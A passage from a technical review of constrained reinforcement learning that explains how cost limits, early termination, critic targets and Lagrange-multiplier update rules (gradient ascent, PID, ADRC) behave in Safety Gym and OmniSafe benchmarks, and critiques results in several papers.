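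The mistake would matter with a graded cost. A robot that incurs a cost of 0.2 at every step stays under a threshold of 0.25 but finishes a 1,000-step episode with a total cost of 200.

Zhang and colleagues apply a different rule in their experiments. They require $Q_C \le 0.1$ in every state the agent visits, because they want policies with no cost at all. At a discount of 0.99, a collision that is certain to happen 229 steps ahead has a discounted cost of 0.1, so the rule in effect forbids foreseeable collisions within roughly that many steps. A steady cost that just satisfied the rule would total 1 per episode, but the threshold doesn't represent an episodic limit and needs no conversion.

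### How many episodes the measured cost covers

Algorithms that compare measured cost with the limit need an average over several episodes, because cost varies so much from one episode to the next. Over 500 evaluation episodes on PointGoal1, Liu and colleagues' SAC-Lag agents had a mean cost of 21.3 and a standard deviation of 24.4. OmniSafe's benchmark setting of 20,000 steps per epoch gives 20 episodes of 1,000 steps. If most of that spread comes from differences between episodes, the 20-episode average has a standard error of 5.5, and λ may go up or down by chance when the true cost is near the limit of 25.

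A longer window reduces the noise but includes episodes from older policies. If the mean cost in five successive epochs is 45, 40, 35, 30 and 20, a window of 100 episodes averages them to 34, so λ keeps rising although the current policy is already under the limit. The standard error falls to 2.4. OmniSafe sets the window with `window_lens`, which its documentation describes as the length for averaging reward, so users should check whether the cost that updates λ goes through the same window. Papers should report the window length.

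The cost measured during training may also come from a slightly different policy than the one in the results table. During training, the agent samples its actions at random from the policy's distribution, while FSRL's evaluation uses the deterministic action by default. The code can hold the noisy policy to a cost of 25 while the noise-free policy has a cost of 15 or 35 in evaluation, and both figures are correct. Comparing the cost from the last training epochs with the evaluation cost shows how large the difference is.

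### Signs of a mismatch

The clearest symptom is an episode cost that settles at a constant multiple of the limit. If runs with limits of 10 and 25 end near 100 and 250, the code is constraining the discounted sum of costs, and the ratio should match the one implied by the discount and episode length. The bug is easier to detect on a velocity task such as HalfCheetah, where an agent that ignores cost reaches almost 1,000, so a false limit of 250 would still bind. On PointGoal1 the false limit would not bind, and the safety method would appear to have no effect.

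Other patterns point to particular errors:

- λ stays at zero although the logged cost is well above the limit. The code may be comparing the limit with a discounted cost that never reaches it, or no limit may have reached the code at all. FSRL's policy classes default to an infinite one.
- Cost settles near a tenth of the limit, with a high λ and a poor return. Someone may have converted 25 to 2.5 by hand for code that already measures episodic cost.
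- Final cost changes greatly when only the cost discount goes from 0.99 to 0.999. Code that holds episodic cost should end near the same figure, whereas code that holds discounted cost would go from about 250 to about 40.
- The critic's average prediction differs from the discounted cost of the same episodes. A steady gap is critic error, which matters most for methods that read the limit off $Q_C$. A prediction near a tenth of the *episodic* cost is normal.

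A simple test finds most of these errors without training an agent. It replaces the simulator with a dummy task that lasts 1,000 steps and returns a cost of 0.025 at each step, then prints the limit and the number that the code subtracts from it. Both numbers should be 25 for an episodic comparison, 2.5 for a discounted comparison with a converted limit, and 0.025 for a per-step comparison, as in CRAX. If the test prints a cost of 2.5 and a limit of 25, the constraint is ten times too loose.

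## Ending episodes early

Episodic cost is summed over steps, so it depends on the episode's length as well as the policy's behavior. A limit of 25 per episode equals an average of 0.025 per step only if the episode runs for 1,000 steps. Many tasks and some algorithms end episodes sooner, so if two policies are equally unsafe at every step, one can meet the limit while the other exceeds it because its episodes last longer.

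### Three ways an episode ends

Episodes most often end at a time limit. In Safety Gym's navigation tasks, every episode runs for 1,000 steps whatever the robot does, so every policy has the same amount of time to incur cost.

In locomotion tasks such as Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid, an episode also ends when the robot falls, which the simulator may detect from the height of the centre of mass. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) calls this rule a loose constraint, because the best policy would stay upright even without it.

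Finally, a safety rule can end the episode when the robot touches a hazard or uses up its cost budget. The table compares each kind of ending for a single policy that incurs a cost of 0.1 per step.

| Ending | Steps | Episodic cost | Cost per step | Within a limit of 25? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time limit | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | no |
| Fall at step 200 | 200 | 20 | 0.1 | yes |
| Stop when cost reaches 25 | 250 | 25 | 0.1 | yes |

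The robot that falls stays under the limit, although it is no safer per step than the one whose cost is four times the limit. The error also affects training. PPO-Lag compares the measured 20 with 25 and lowers λ, so the sooner the agent falls, the less training penalizes cost. Ray and colleagues' cost rate avoids this problem because it is 0.1 in all three rows, four times the 0.025 that the limit implies.

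Cost per step can also be misleading. On a velocity task, the robot breaks the speed limit only after it has accelerated, so a fall in the first 200 steps ends the episode before the part with the most cost. Short episodes might also explain the near-zero costs of the safety-starter-agents methods on Humanoid, and the episode lengths would confirm or rule this out.

### Stopping at the budget

Some algorithms end episodes early on purpose. Sun and colleagues start from a CMDP and build an ordinary decision problem with no constraint, the early-terminated MDP. The code keeps a running total $b_t$ of the episode's cost and changes the reward to

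$$r'_t = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } b_t \le d \\ r_e & \text{if } b_t > d, \end{cases}$$

where $r_e$ is a termination reward. Once the total exceeds $d$, the episode moves to an end state that it can't leave. Any base learner can then train on the new problem without a multiplier. Sun and colleagues prove that if $r_e$ is low enough, the best policy for this problem is also the best policy for the original CMDP.

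The proof assumes a deterministic task. In a random task, the two problems differ because the stopping rule applies to every episode, while the CMDP limits only the average cost. A policy whose episodes have a total cost of either 0 or 50 can meet the average limit, but the rule would stop all of its high-cost episodes.

Stopping early saves experience, since the agent doesn't spend time learning how to behave after a violation. For small deterministic tasks in which entering a forbidden state ends the episode, Sun and colleagues compare the best worst-case regret, the reward lost while learning. With $|S|$ states, of which $|S_c|$ are forbidden, the original problem has at least

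$$\frac{|S|}{|S| - |S_c| + 1}$$

times the regret of the early-terminated one. If 50 of 100 states are forbidden, the ratio is about 2.

The drawback is that the agent sees less of the task. In a two-dimensional maze with lava, a random agent whose episodes end at the lava visits a much smaller area than one that can walk across it. Sun and colleagues call this limited state visitation and consider it the main obstacle for standard algorithms. They address it with a context model, a recurrent network that summarises recent experience and helps the policy generalise to states it has rarely seen.

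A budget above zero creates another difficulty, since the right action can depend on how much of the budget is left. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) describes two routes that pass through a hazard and cross halfway. Each route is within the budget, but a robot that switches routes at the crossing exceeds it. A policy whose only input is the robot's position has no information about which route the robot took. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend adding both the remaining budget and the remaining time to the state. In their own experiments, they mostly avoid the problem by setting the budget to zero and ending the episode at the first cost, though they acknowledge that some tasks can't be solved that way.

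### Sauté and the remaining budget

Sauté RL, from Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, adds the remaining budget to the state but lets the episode continue. The budget variable $z$ starts at $d$ and changes at every step according to

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma_c}.$$

With no discounting, $z$ falls from 25 to 24 after one unsafe step. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, it rises from 25 to 25.25 after a safe step. This is because the budget applies to discounted cost, so the user again has to convert the episodic limit. The agent earns its normal reward while $z$ is at least zero. Once $z$ is negative, the agent gets a fixed penalty at every step until the episode ends.

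Sootla and colleagues wrote Sauté as a wrapper around the task, so it works with PPO, TRPO, SAC or a model-based learner. In theory, the penalty for exceeding the safety budget should be infinite, but they show that the optimal values for a finite penalty approach those for an infinite one as the penalty grows. The user has to choose the size of the penalty, and if it is too small, the agent may still learn to exceed the budget.

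Sauté doesn't shorten the episode, so its failures appear in the reported cost. In OmniSafe's benchmark, PPO with Sauté did badly on CarButton1, with a mean cost of 51.88 and a return of −1.72. A method that ends the episode when the cost reaches the budget can't produce a cost that high, however badly the policy behaves.

### Costs of exactly 25.00

OmniSafe also includes early-terminated versions of PPO and TRPO. Ji and colleagues explain in a footnote to their benchmark that some of these methods have costs of exactly 25.00 because the episode stops when the violation goes beyond the set range.

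Each unsafe step on these tasks adds 1 to the cost, so a rule that waited for the cost to exceed 25 would end episodes at 26. The code must instead end them when the cost reaches 25. No episode can then have a higher cost, so the mean can be 25.00 only if practically every episode reached the limit and was cut short. The agents in those cells didn't learn to keep the cost below the limit, and their returns count only the reward they collected before the stop.

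Plain TRPO, which ignores cost, gives a rough estimate of how much the agents learned from early termination, as opposed to just having their episodes cut short. On CarGoal1, its return was 36.60 and its cost 55.58 over 1,000 steps. If both accumulate at a steady rate, cost reaches 25 at about step 450, when the return is 16.5. The table shows the same calculation for four tasks in OmniSafe's benchmark.

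| Task | Plain TRPO, return / cost | Step at which cost reaches 25 | Return by that step | Early-terminated TRPO, return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointGoal1 | 27.20 / 45.88 | 545 | 14.8 | 16.31 |
| CarGoal1 | 36.60 / 55.58 | 450 | 16.5 | 22.09 |
| PointButton1 | 30.61 / 134.38 | 186 | 5.7 | 9.52 |
| CarButton1 | 21.98 / 343.22 | 73 | 1.6 | 4.34 |

On PointGoal1, agents trained with early termination earned only about 10% more reward than an agent that ignores cost would have earned under the same stopping rule, a difference well within the spread between runs. The gains on the other three tasks are larger, so the agents learned to get more reward from the same cost budget. The estimate is crude because real costs come in bursts and some of plain TRPO's episodes never reach a cost of 25.

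Later papers can repeat these numbers without the footnote. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) cites the 22.09 as the best earlier return from a model-free method that satisfies a cost budget of 25, which the stopping rule guarantees. Without early termination, TRPO-Lag had a return of 27.04 on the same task at a cost of 26.80, exceeding the budget by less than 2. A strict feasibility test ranks the early-terminated agent higher, but few people would choose it for a robot that had to work for the full 1,000 steps.

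### PointGoal1 with and without a stop at the hazard

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (*ROSARL*, 2023) tested the same algorithms on PointGoal1 with two rules for ending episodes. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps in the original task, but in their version, PointGoal1-Hard, touching a hazard ends the episode with a reward of −1. They compared TRPO, TRPO-Lag and CPO, all from Ray and colleagues' code, with their own TRPO-Minmax, which has no cost limit. TRPO-Minmax replaces the reward at an unsafe state with a penalty estimated from the agent's value predictions, roughly the lowest value minus the highest.

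On the Hard version, the three baselines performed similarly over ten seeds, with high returns and relatively high failure rates. Their episodes were short on average, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues conclude that the baselines had learned risky policies that collect reward quickly and probably end in a collision. TRPO-Minmax failed far less often and had somewhat lower returns.

Ending each episode at the first touch weakens the baselines' constraint. An episode's cost is then at most 1, so it can never exceed a limit of 25. TRPO-Lag therefore doesn't raise λ, and is in effect plain TRPO with a −1 at the end. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested a limit of 25, but their main comparison uses a limit of 0, the best they found. Even then, the cost exceeds the limit by at most 1 per episode. In OmniSafe's benchmark of the original task, plain TRPO exceeds a limit of 25 by about 21. Under plain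 gradient ascent, λ would therefore rise at least 20 times more slowly on the Hard version unless someone also raised its learning rate. This may explain the similar results of TRPO and TRPO-Lag as much as any weakness of Lagrangian methods does.

On the original task, where unsafe states do not end the episode, TRPO-Minmax still incurred less cost than the baselines during training but struggled to earn reward. Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out that their theory covers only unsafe states that end the episode. A paper that reported results for only one of the two versions of the task would give a very different impression of the method.

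They also say the order of the baselines by cumulative cost (TRPO highest, then TRPO-Lag, then CPO) is consistent with Ray and colleagues' benchmark. In that benchmark, though, CPO exceeded the cost limit by far more than TRPO-Lag did.

### Time limits and true endings in the critics

The critics' training targets should depend on why an episode ended. After a fall there is no more reward or cost, so the cost critic's target for the last step is just $c_t$. If the episode hit a time limit, the robot could have continued, so the target should still include the critic's prediction for the next state.

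Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI's Gym interface, returns two flags, `terminated` for a true ending and `truncated` for a time limit. Older Gym code has a single `done` flag. A common mistake when porting old code is to combine the two flags and use the result to zero the next state's value.

Suppose a walking robot earns 3 per step and the reward critic correctly predicts 300 at a discount of 0.99. If the code sets the value after the time limit to zero, the last step gets a temporal-difference error of 3 − 300 = −297 instead of 0, which makes a good action look very bad. With $\ell = 0.95$ in GAE, about half of that error still reaches the action ten steps earlier. The same mistake in the cost critic makes the last action look too safe, because a robot with a predicted future cost of 2.5 appears to have avoided all of it by reaching the time limit at step 1,000.

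The predictions also drift over time. For a policy that incurs a cost of 0.025 per step, at a discount of 0.99, the discounted cost left before the cutoff averages about 2.25 over a 1,000-step episode, 10% below the correct 2.5. The gap grows with shorter episodes and higher discounts, to 43% for 200-step episodes at the same discount and 63% for 1,000-step episodes at a discount of 0.999. It is worth checking before raising the cost discount to account for distant hazards.

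Treating the time limit as an ending is legitimate only if the observation includes the remaining time, as Sun and colleagues recommend for tasks with a budget. The critic can then learn that little cost remains near step 1,000. Without this information, it has to make the same prediction for a given position at step 10 and at step 990.

The reverse mistake is to treat a fall as a time limit. The estimated return then includes the reward critic's prediction of rewards that the robot will never collect, so falling barely lowers the estimate and the agent has little incentive to stay upright.

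Even correct code can give an agent an incentive to end an episode. A true ending stops future cost as well as future reward, and the Lagrangian objective values each further step at $r - \lambda c$. Plain TRPO on PointGoal1 averages 0.027 reward and 0.046 cost per step, so when λ is above about 0.6, each further step of that behaviour has negative value. If touching a hazard ended the episode, the agent would do better by driving into one. The termination reward $r_e$ is meant to prevent this, and it must be lower when λ is higher.

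The dummy task from the cost check also shows whether the code mistakenly treats the time limit as a true ending. With a constant cost of 0.025 and no clock in the observation, the cost critic should settle at 2.5, or about 10% lower if the code makes this mistake.

### What to report

Episode length belongs in the results table next to return and cost, as a mean over the same evaluation episodes. If it is 1,000 for every method, the episodic costs are comparable. If not, readers also need:

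- The cost per step, or the cost per 1,000 steps, which puts a limit of 25 back on its usual scale. In the earlier example the falling robot's figure would be 100.
- The fraction of episodes that ended in a fall and the fraction that a safety rule stopped.
- The termination rule in training and in evaluation, given separately, including whether the rule stops at the limit or just above it.
- The termination reward, if there is one.

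Training with a stopping rule is a legitimate method, and the fairest way to compare it with a Lagrangian baseline is to switch the rule off for evaluation and run both policies for the full 1,000 steps. The early-terminated policy may then do badly after its budget runs out, because its training episodes always ended at that point. That is a weakness if the robot has to keep going. If the real system has an emergency stop, evaluating with the rule on is more realistic, but every method needs the same rule. The useful figures are then how often the stop triggers and how much reward each method earns before it does.

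## Tuning the Lagrange multiplier

PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag update λ each epoch from the measured cost, usually by gradient ascent or PID control. With badly chosen settings, either method can produce an agent that ignores the cost limit, one that collects almost no reward, or one that alternates between the two.

### Why gradient ascent overshoots

Gradient ascent adds a multiple of the excess cost to λ after every epoch:

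$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(\lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C - d),\; 0\big).$$

So λ is a running total of past violations, which makes it respond late. In a toy model, learning for reward alone raises the agent's cost by 10 per epoch, and each unit of λ lowers it by 10 per epoch, so cost holds steady at λ = 1. The cost limit is 25, η is 0.02, and λ is 0 when cost reaches the limit. In each epoch the code measures cost, updates λ and trains the policy with the new λ. The last two columns show the same model under a PI rule, explained below.

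| Epoch | Cost, gradient ascent | λ | Cost, PI | λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25.0 | 0.00 | 25.0 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 35.0 | 0.20 | 35.0 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 43.0 | 0.56 | 38.0 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 47.4 | 1.01 | 36.9 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 47.3 | 1.45 | 34.0 | 1.33 |
| 7 | 34.7 | 2.00 | 27.9 | 1.20 |
| 8 | 24.6 | 2.00 | 26.0 | 1.12 |
| 11 | 2.5 | 0.98 | 24.1 | 0.99 |
| 15 | 25.6 | 0.01 | 24.8 | 0.99 |

Under gradient ascent, λ reaches 1 in epoch 4, when cost is already 47.4. Cost then begins to fall but is still above the limit, so λ keeps rising. By epoch 8, cost is back at the limit, but λ is twice as high as it needs to be, so cost keeps falling to 2.5. The rule lowers λ while cost is below the limit, and by epoch 15 a new cycle has begun.

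The mean cost over this 14-epoch cycle is 25.0. The run would appear feasible in a results table that averages over whole cycles, although its cost exceeds the limit in six of the 14 epochs.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) shows the same pattern in real training with the four-legged Doggo robot. Cost and λ both oscillated, with λ a quarter of a cycle behind. Control engineers know this lag from integral control, which acts on the accumulated error, and Stooke and colleagues point out that the gradient-ascent rule is exactly an integral controller.

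Raising η makes the swings in cost smaller and shorter. At η = 0.1, the toy model's cost peaks at 35 and its cycle lasts six epochs. But λ still moves between 0 and 2, and it now rises from 0 to 2 in two epochs, so the policy's objective changes abruptly.

### The PID rule

PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, the three signals the rule combines. At each update it computes

$$\Delta = J_C - d, \qquad I \leftarrow \max(I + \Delta,\, 0), \qquad D = \max(J_C - J_C^{\text{prev}},\, 0),$$

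$$\lambda = \max\big(K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,D,\; 0\big).$$

With $K_P = K_D = 0$, only the integral term $K_I I$ remains, and PID reduces to gradient ascent with $K_I$ in place of η. The proportional term responds to the current violation and disappears when cost returns to the limit. The derivative term responds to rising cost, even below the limit, and is set to zero when cost is falling so that it doesn't slow the recovery.

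The PI columns in the table use the same integral rate of 0.02 plus $K_P$ = 0.05, with no derivative term. In epoch 2 the proportional term contributes 0.5 to λ and the integral term only 0.2. Cost peaks at 38 instead of 47.4 and settles near the limit. A derivative gain of 0.03 would have added 0.3 to λ in epoch 2, because cost had just risen by 10.

Stooke and colleagues explain the improvement by extending a 1988 analysis by John Platt and Alan Barr. Let $x$ be the parameters being trained, $g$ the excess cost, and α and β the strengths of the integral and proportional terms. If both the parameters and λ change continuously, then

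$$\ddot{x} + \big(A + \beta\,\nabla g\,\nabla g^{\top}\big)\,\dot{x} + \alpha\, g\,\nabla g = 0,$$

where the matrix $A$ depends on the curvature of the objective and the constraint. This is the equation of an oscillator. The term with α pushes $x$ back towards the constraint like a spring, and the term in brackets is friction. Gradient ascent has only the friction in $A$, while the proportional term adds more and can never reduce it.

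Library versions differ from the formula. OmniSafe's PID code starts the integral at the initial λ, smooths the proportional signal over time, and computes the derivative from a smoothed cost and its value several updates earlier. The smoothing factor is usually 0.95, so a sudden violation has only 5% of its full effect on the proportional term in the first update. This smoothing makes λ less sensitive to noise but removes much of the fast response that the proportional term is meant to provide.

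The derivative is also wrong at the start, because the code initially compares the smoothed cost with zero and so treats a constant cost of 50 as rising. After ten updates the false rise is about 20, which adds 0.2 to λ at a gain of 0.01. The formula in the code's comments is wrong too. It adds the three terms to the previous λ, while the code recomputes λ from them at each update. A group that implemented the formula from the comments would get a different controller.

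### Starting value, upper bound and scale

Starting λ at 0 lets the agent learn the task before the penalty has much weight, but causes more violations early in training. A high starting value does the opposite. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* warns that too large an initial value or learning rate can leave the agent with a low reward, and that too small a value can lead to violations. The starting value matters little when λ changes quickly, but when λ changes slowly, the starting value may account for most of λ throughout the run.

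λ needs an upper bound because it can rise much faster than it falls. Cost can exceed a limit of 25 by hundreds, but it can't be more than 25 below it. Suppose an agent on HalfCheetah ignores the speed limit and overshoots by 900 per episode. Plain gradient ascent at η = 0.035 adds 31.5 to λ in each epoch, so three epochs take it to about 95. Even if the agent then incurred no cost, λ would take 108 epochs to return to zero, and for most of that time the agent would learn almost nothing about reward. With a bound of 10, the same recovery takes 12 epochs.

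An upper bound on the Lagrange multiplier λ in a configuration file may have no effect. OmniSafe's PID class takes a maximum penalty, typically 100, but applies it only when two normalisation switches, `sum_norm` and `diff_norm`, are both off. `sum_norm` is normally on, so the maximum is normally ignored. Turning on `diff_norm` limits λ to 1. OmniSafe's gradient-ascent class has no upper bound unless the user sets one.

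Most implementations, including SafePO, divide the combined objective by 1 + λ so that a large λ doesn't destabilise the policy. Stooke and colleagues did this for their gradient-ascent baselines as well as for PID. Cost then has a weight of λ/(1 + λ) in the objective, which is 50% at λ = 1, 91% at λ = 10 and 99% at λ = 100. Raising λ from 10 to 100 therefore changes the policy's objective very little, but greatly lengthens the recovery.

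The shares are only meaningful if reward and cost have similar scales. As with reward normalisation, multiplying every reward by 10 changes the λ that a task needs by the same factor, so the gains and the starting value have to grow tenfold too. Stooke and colleagues remove this dependence by multiplying the cost gradient by

$$\beta_k = \frac{\lVert \nabla J_R \rVert}{\lVert \nabla J_C \rVert},$$

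which makes the two gradients equal in size at λ = 1. They tested this on PointGoal1 with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10. Without the factor the three runs behaved very differently, and with it their learning curves were nearly identical.

This ratio magnifies noise when a policy almost never incurs cost, just as normalising tiny cost advantages does. Spoor and colleagues smooth β over successive updates, which reduces the jumps.

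### Early evidence on how fast λ should move

In 2020, Stooke and colleagues compared gradient ascent with PI control over a wide range of $K_I$ on four Safety Gym tasks with the Point, Car and Doggo robots. They scored each run by its final return and its total violations over training. Each data point is an average of four runs.

On DoggoGoal2 with a limit of 50, raising $K_I$ under gradient ascent made the oscillations shorter and smaller until they disappeared, but high values also reduced return. On DoggoButton1, $K_I$ = 0.1 made the cost share λ/(1 + λ) swing between its extremes, leaving the agent few updates in which to learn to increase reward. Adding a proportional gain of 0.25 or 1 damped most of the oscillation at every $K_I$ above 0.0001, and return stayed fairly high for $K_I$ up to about 0.1. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot on DoggoButton1 and slowed the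 rise of cost towards the limit.

This was good evidence for PI control, since the baseline got the same sweep of $K_I$ as the new method. However, the group tuned the gains by hand, and their policy network included an LSTM, a recurrent layer that PPO-Lag in the standard libraries doesn't have. In 2020 they called their results a new state of the art on Safety Gym, having beaten the 2019 baselines.

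Two years later, Linrui Zhang and colleagues varied the learning rate of λ in two off-policy methods from SafeRL-Kit. They tested an ordinary Lagrangian method on a speed-limit task and Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC), which uses a neural network to predict a separate λ for each state, in a driving simulator. Higher rates made λ oscillate and could sharply reduce performance, especially in FAC. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the learning rate for λ far below the policy's, and use 0.00001 for λ and 0.0003 for the policy.

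The advice seems to conflict with the 2020 result, where a faster λ reduced oscillation. Part of the difference comes from the number of updates and the scale of the cost. Off-policy code can update λ at every gradient step, perhaps a million times in a run, and Zhang and colleagues compare a discounted cost prediction with a limit of 0.1. If the cost exceeds the limit by 1, a rate of 0.00001 adds 1 to λ every 100,000 updates. An on-policy run of 500 epochs would barely change λ at that rate.

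The convergence proofs also assume that λ changes more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues note that, in practice, the agent may therefore violate the constraint for many updates before the penalty takes full effect. Because the theory describes only where training ends up, a group that also cares about violations during training has reason to update λ faster than the proofs assume.

### Twenty-five fixed multipliers on eight tasks

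Spoor and colleagues measured how close an automatic rule comes to the best λ a researcher could have picked by hand, which none of the work above showed. They released the study in October 2025 and revised it under its current title in March 2026. They used four navigation tasks with the Point robot (Circle, Goal, Button and Push, all at level 1) and four velocity tasks (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant).

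For each task they trained PPO with 25 fixed values of λ, spaced logarithmically from 0.1 to 10, and ten seeds per value, for a total of 2,000 runs. They then trained three methods (the best fixed λ, gradient ascent and PID) at two cost limits per task, again with ten seeds, which added 480 runs. Together the runs took about 57,000 CPU core-hours, or 148 days on a 16-core machine.

Plotting the mean return against the mean cost for each fixed λ gives a return-cost frontier for the task. Its slope is the return gained per extra unit of allowed cost, and its shape varies a lot between tasks. On Circle the curve is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat beyond it, so tightening the limit from 100 to 50 barely changes the return, but tightening it from 20 to 10 lowers it noticeably. On Button the slope is roughly constant. On Hopper the curve is steep below 25, flatter up to about 300,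 and steep again above that.

For each cost limit, the table lists the fixed λ that the group chose and the method with the highest return among those whose mean cost met the limit. The limits are 10 and 25 for navigation, and 25 and 400 for velocity.

| Task | Fixed λ, lower limit | Fixed λ, higher limit | Best at lower limit | Best at higher limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circle1 | 1.07 | 0.80 | fixed | PID |
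| Goal1 | 4.67 | 2.31 | gradient ascent | none feasible |
| Button1 | 7.95 | 4.33 | gradient ascent | PID |
| Push1 | 2.24 | 0.73 | gradient ascent | PID |
| Hopper | 1.11 | 0.07 | gradient ascent | PID |
| Walker2d | 1.19 | 0.53 | gradient ascent | gradient ascent |
| HalfCheetah | 1.70 | 0.79 | PID | fixed |
| Ant | 1.28 | 0.61 | PID | gradient ascent |

Gradient ascent is best in seven of the 16 cases, PID in six and the fixed λ in two. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no update rule is consistently best and that the ranking depends on the cost limit, so they recommend testing at several limits.

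The chosen λ ranges from 0.07 to 7.95, even though every run balanced the two gradients. Stooke and colleagues had hoped that balancing would bring the best λ close to 1, but it did so only roughly, and a value tuned on one of these tasks would fail on most of the others.

Push1 is the clearest example of a ranking that changes with the cost limit. At a limit of 10, only gradient ascent was feasible, with a cost of 8.88 against 10.68 for PID and 11.88 for the fixed λ. At 25, only PID was feasible, with a cost of 20.36 against 25.35 for gradient ascent and 28.05 for the fixed λ. But each time, the infeasible automatic rule exceeded the limit by less than one unit of cost. The standard error of a ten-seed mean here is about 0.7, so a different set of seeds could easily have made both rules feasible. Gradient ascent also met the limit of 10 mostly by failing to do the task, with a return of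 0.59 compared with 4.38 at the limit of 25.

The fixed λ did worse than its name suggests. It was read off a smoothed curve of cost against λ, and the smoothing sometimes gave the wrong value. On Circle1, the chosen λ gave a cost of only 4.75 against a limit of 25. On Ant at the same limit, it gave a mean return of −2,602 with a standard deviation of 6,697, so at least one of the ten agents must have failed badly. The fixed λ therefore does not give an upper bound on what Lagrangian methods can achieve.

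Fixed multipliers also gave less consistent costs across seeds. On the velocity tasks with a limit of 400, the standard deviation of cost was 199 to 428 for a fixed λ, 35 to 191 for gradient ascent, and 25 to 132 for PID. This is probably because a fixed λ does not adjust to bring a run's cost towards the limit. If the frontier is close to a straight line whose slope matches λ, every policy along it scores about the same, so different seeds can end up anywhere on it.

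The PID results need the most caution. The study used one setting, $K_P = K_I$ = 0.0001 and $K_D$ = 0, so it tested PI control rather than full PID, as the group acknowledges. The gains are also so small that an excess cost of 25 makes the proportional term 0.0025, which is negligible beside the λ of 0.5 to 8 that most of these tasks need. That leaves the integral term, which is a slow form of gradient ascent.

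On Goal1 with a limit of 10, PID finished with a cost of 27.47. An excess of 17.47 adds about 0.0017 to λ per update, or 3.1 over 1,750 updates. Since λ starts at 1, it would reach about 4.1, and the fixed λ for this case was 4.67. The estimate is rough because the excess was probably larger early on, but PID's λ may well have been too low for nearly the whole run. Gradient ascent had a rate of 0.035, so the same excess cost would raise λ 350 times as fast as it does through $K_I$. Even if the code used Adam, which takes steps of about 0.035 whatever the excess, λ could move about 20 times as fast as under PID.

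The other navigation results fit this explanation. PID met the limit in all three cases where the chosen fixed λ was close to 1 or below, but in only one of the five where λ was above 2. The study therefore shows that the two rules as configured have no stable ranking, but it provides little evidence on whether a well-tuned PID rule beats gradient ascent. The usual gains in OmniSafe (0.1, 0.01 and 0.01) and the defaults in FSRL (0.05, 0.0005 and 0.1) are all well above the values in the study.

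The averages cover only the end of training, so they can't show whether PID reduces violations earlier, which was its main advantage in the 2020 experiments. All 2,480 runs also used PPO as the base learner. In a preliminary test with SAC on Circle1, with 15 fixed values and five seeds, the frontier had a different shape and PPO-Lag had the better trade-off between return and cost.

### ADRC updates

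A newer proposal, *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) to tune the multiplier. This control engineering method treats everything unknown about a system as one disturbance, estimates it from measurements and cancels it. Here the only measurement is the episodic cost.

The rule makes two changes to PID. It replaces the limit $d$ with a moving target $r$, which starts at the agent's current cost and shrinks smoothly to $d$. If cost starts at 60 and isn't changing, then at a shrinking speed $c_r$ of 0.1 the target is about 51 after ten updates, 39 after 20 and 26 after 50. With $e = J_C - r$ as the distance from the target, the new multiplier is

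$$\lambda = (k_p + \omega k_d)\,e + (k_d + \omega)\,\dot{e} + \omega k_p \int e\,dt - \ddot{r}.$$

The other change is the gain ω, which controls how quickly the code updates its estimate of the disturbance. It appears in all three PID terms, and the code recomputes it during training from recent changes in cost. With a constant target and suitable gains, the formula becomes ordinary PID.

Mingxu Zhang and colleagues claim reductions of up to 74% in violation rate, 89% in the size of violations and 67% in average cost. For their main comparison, the table gives the percentage of training in which agents violated the limit.

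| Base learner | CarPush: gradient ascent | PID | ADRC | RacecarGoal: gradient ascent | PID | ADRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 68 | 62 | 42 | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| TRPO | 55 | 45 | 29 | 64 | 49 | 34 |
| DDPG | 66 | 52 | 47 | 71 | 72 | 68 |
| TD3 | 81 | 70 | 41 | 75 | 73 | 71 |

ADRC has the lowest rate in all eight comparisons, but by uneven margins. On RacecarGoal, it reduces the rate relative to PID by 35% with PPO but by 5% or less with the two off-policy learners. Results also vary widely between runs, with standard deviations for PPO on that task of 25 points for PID and 22 for ADRC.

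The three headline percentages match a single row of the paper's sensitivity test on RacecarGoal with PPO. In that test, ADRC with $k_p$ = 0.01 had a violation rate of 20.43%, an average violation of 2.50 and an average cost of 15.42, while PID had 79.25%, 23.88 and 46.44. These are reductions of 74%, 89.5% and 67%. The claim therefore appears to compare the best of three ADRC settings with PID at its default gains, on one task. The paper reports no return for this test, and an average cost of 15.42 under a limit of 25 suggests the ADRC agent may have given up some reward.

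Every baseline ran on OmniSafe's defaults for every task: a learning rate of 0.035 for gradient ascent, gains of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01 for PID, and a starting λ of 0.001. For their own method, ADRC, the group tried five values of $c_r$ and three each of $k_p$ and $k_d$. They argue that ADRC is robust because every value beat the baselines. That is true for violation rate and average cost, but at $k_d$ = 0.1 the average violation was larger than PID's (9.12 against 7.04). The violation rate also depended strongly on $k_p$, ranging from 20% at $k_p$ = 0.01 to 70% at $k_p$ = 1. A sweep of the PID gains on RacecarGoal would show how much of ADRC's lead comes from the new rule.

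Their ablation is more informative. On RacecarGoal with PPO, removing the moving target raised the violation rate from 33% to 65%, and removing the adaptive gain raised it to 54%. An ordinary PID rule with a moving target would be a useful extra baseline, and the change could be made in a few lines of code.

The theoretical results apply to a simplified system in which cost responds smoothly to λ. Mingxu Zhang and colleagues say this system isn't a model of the environment, and they don't claim safety in individual episodes.

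### A tuning procedure

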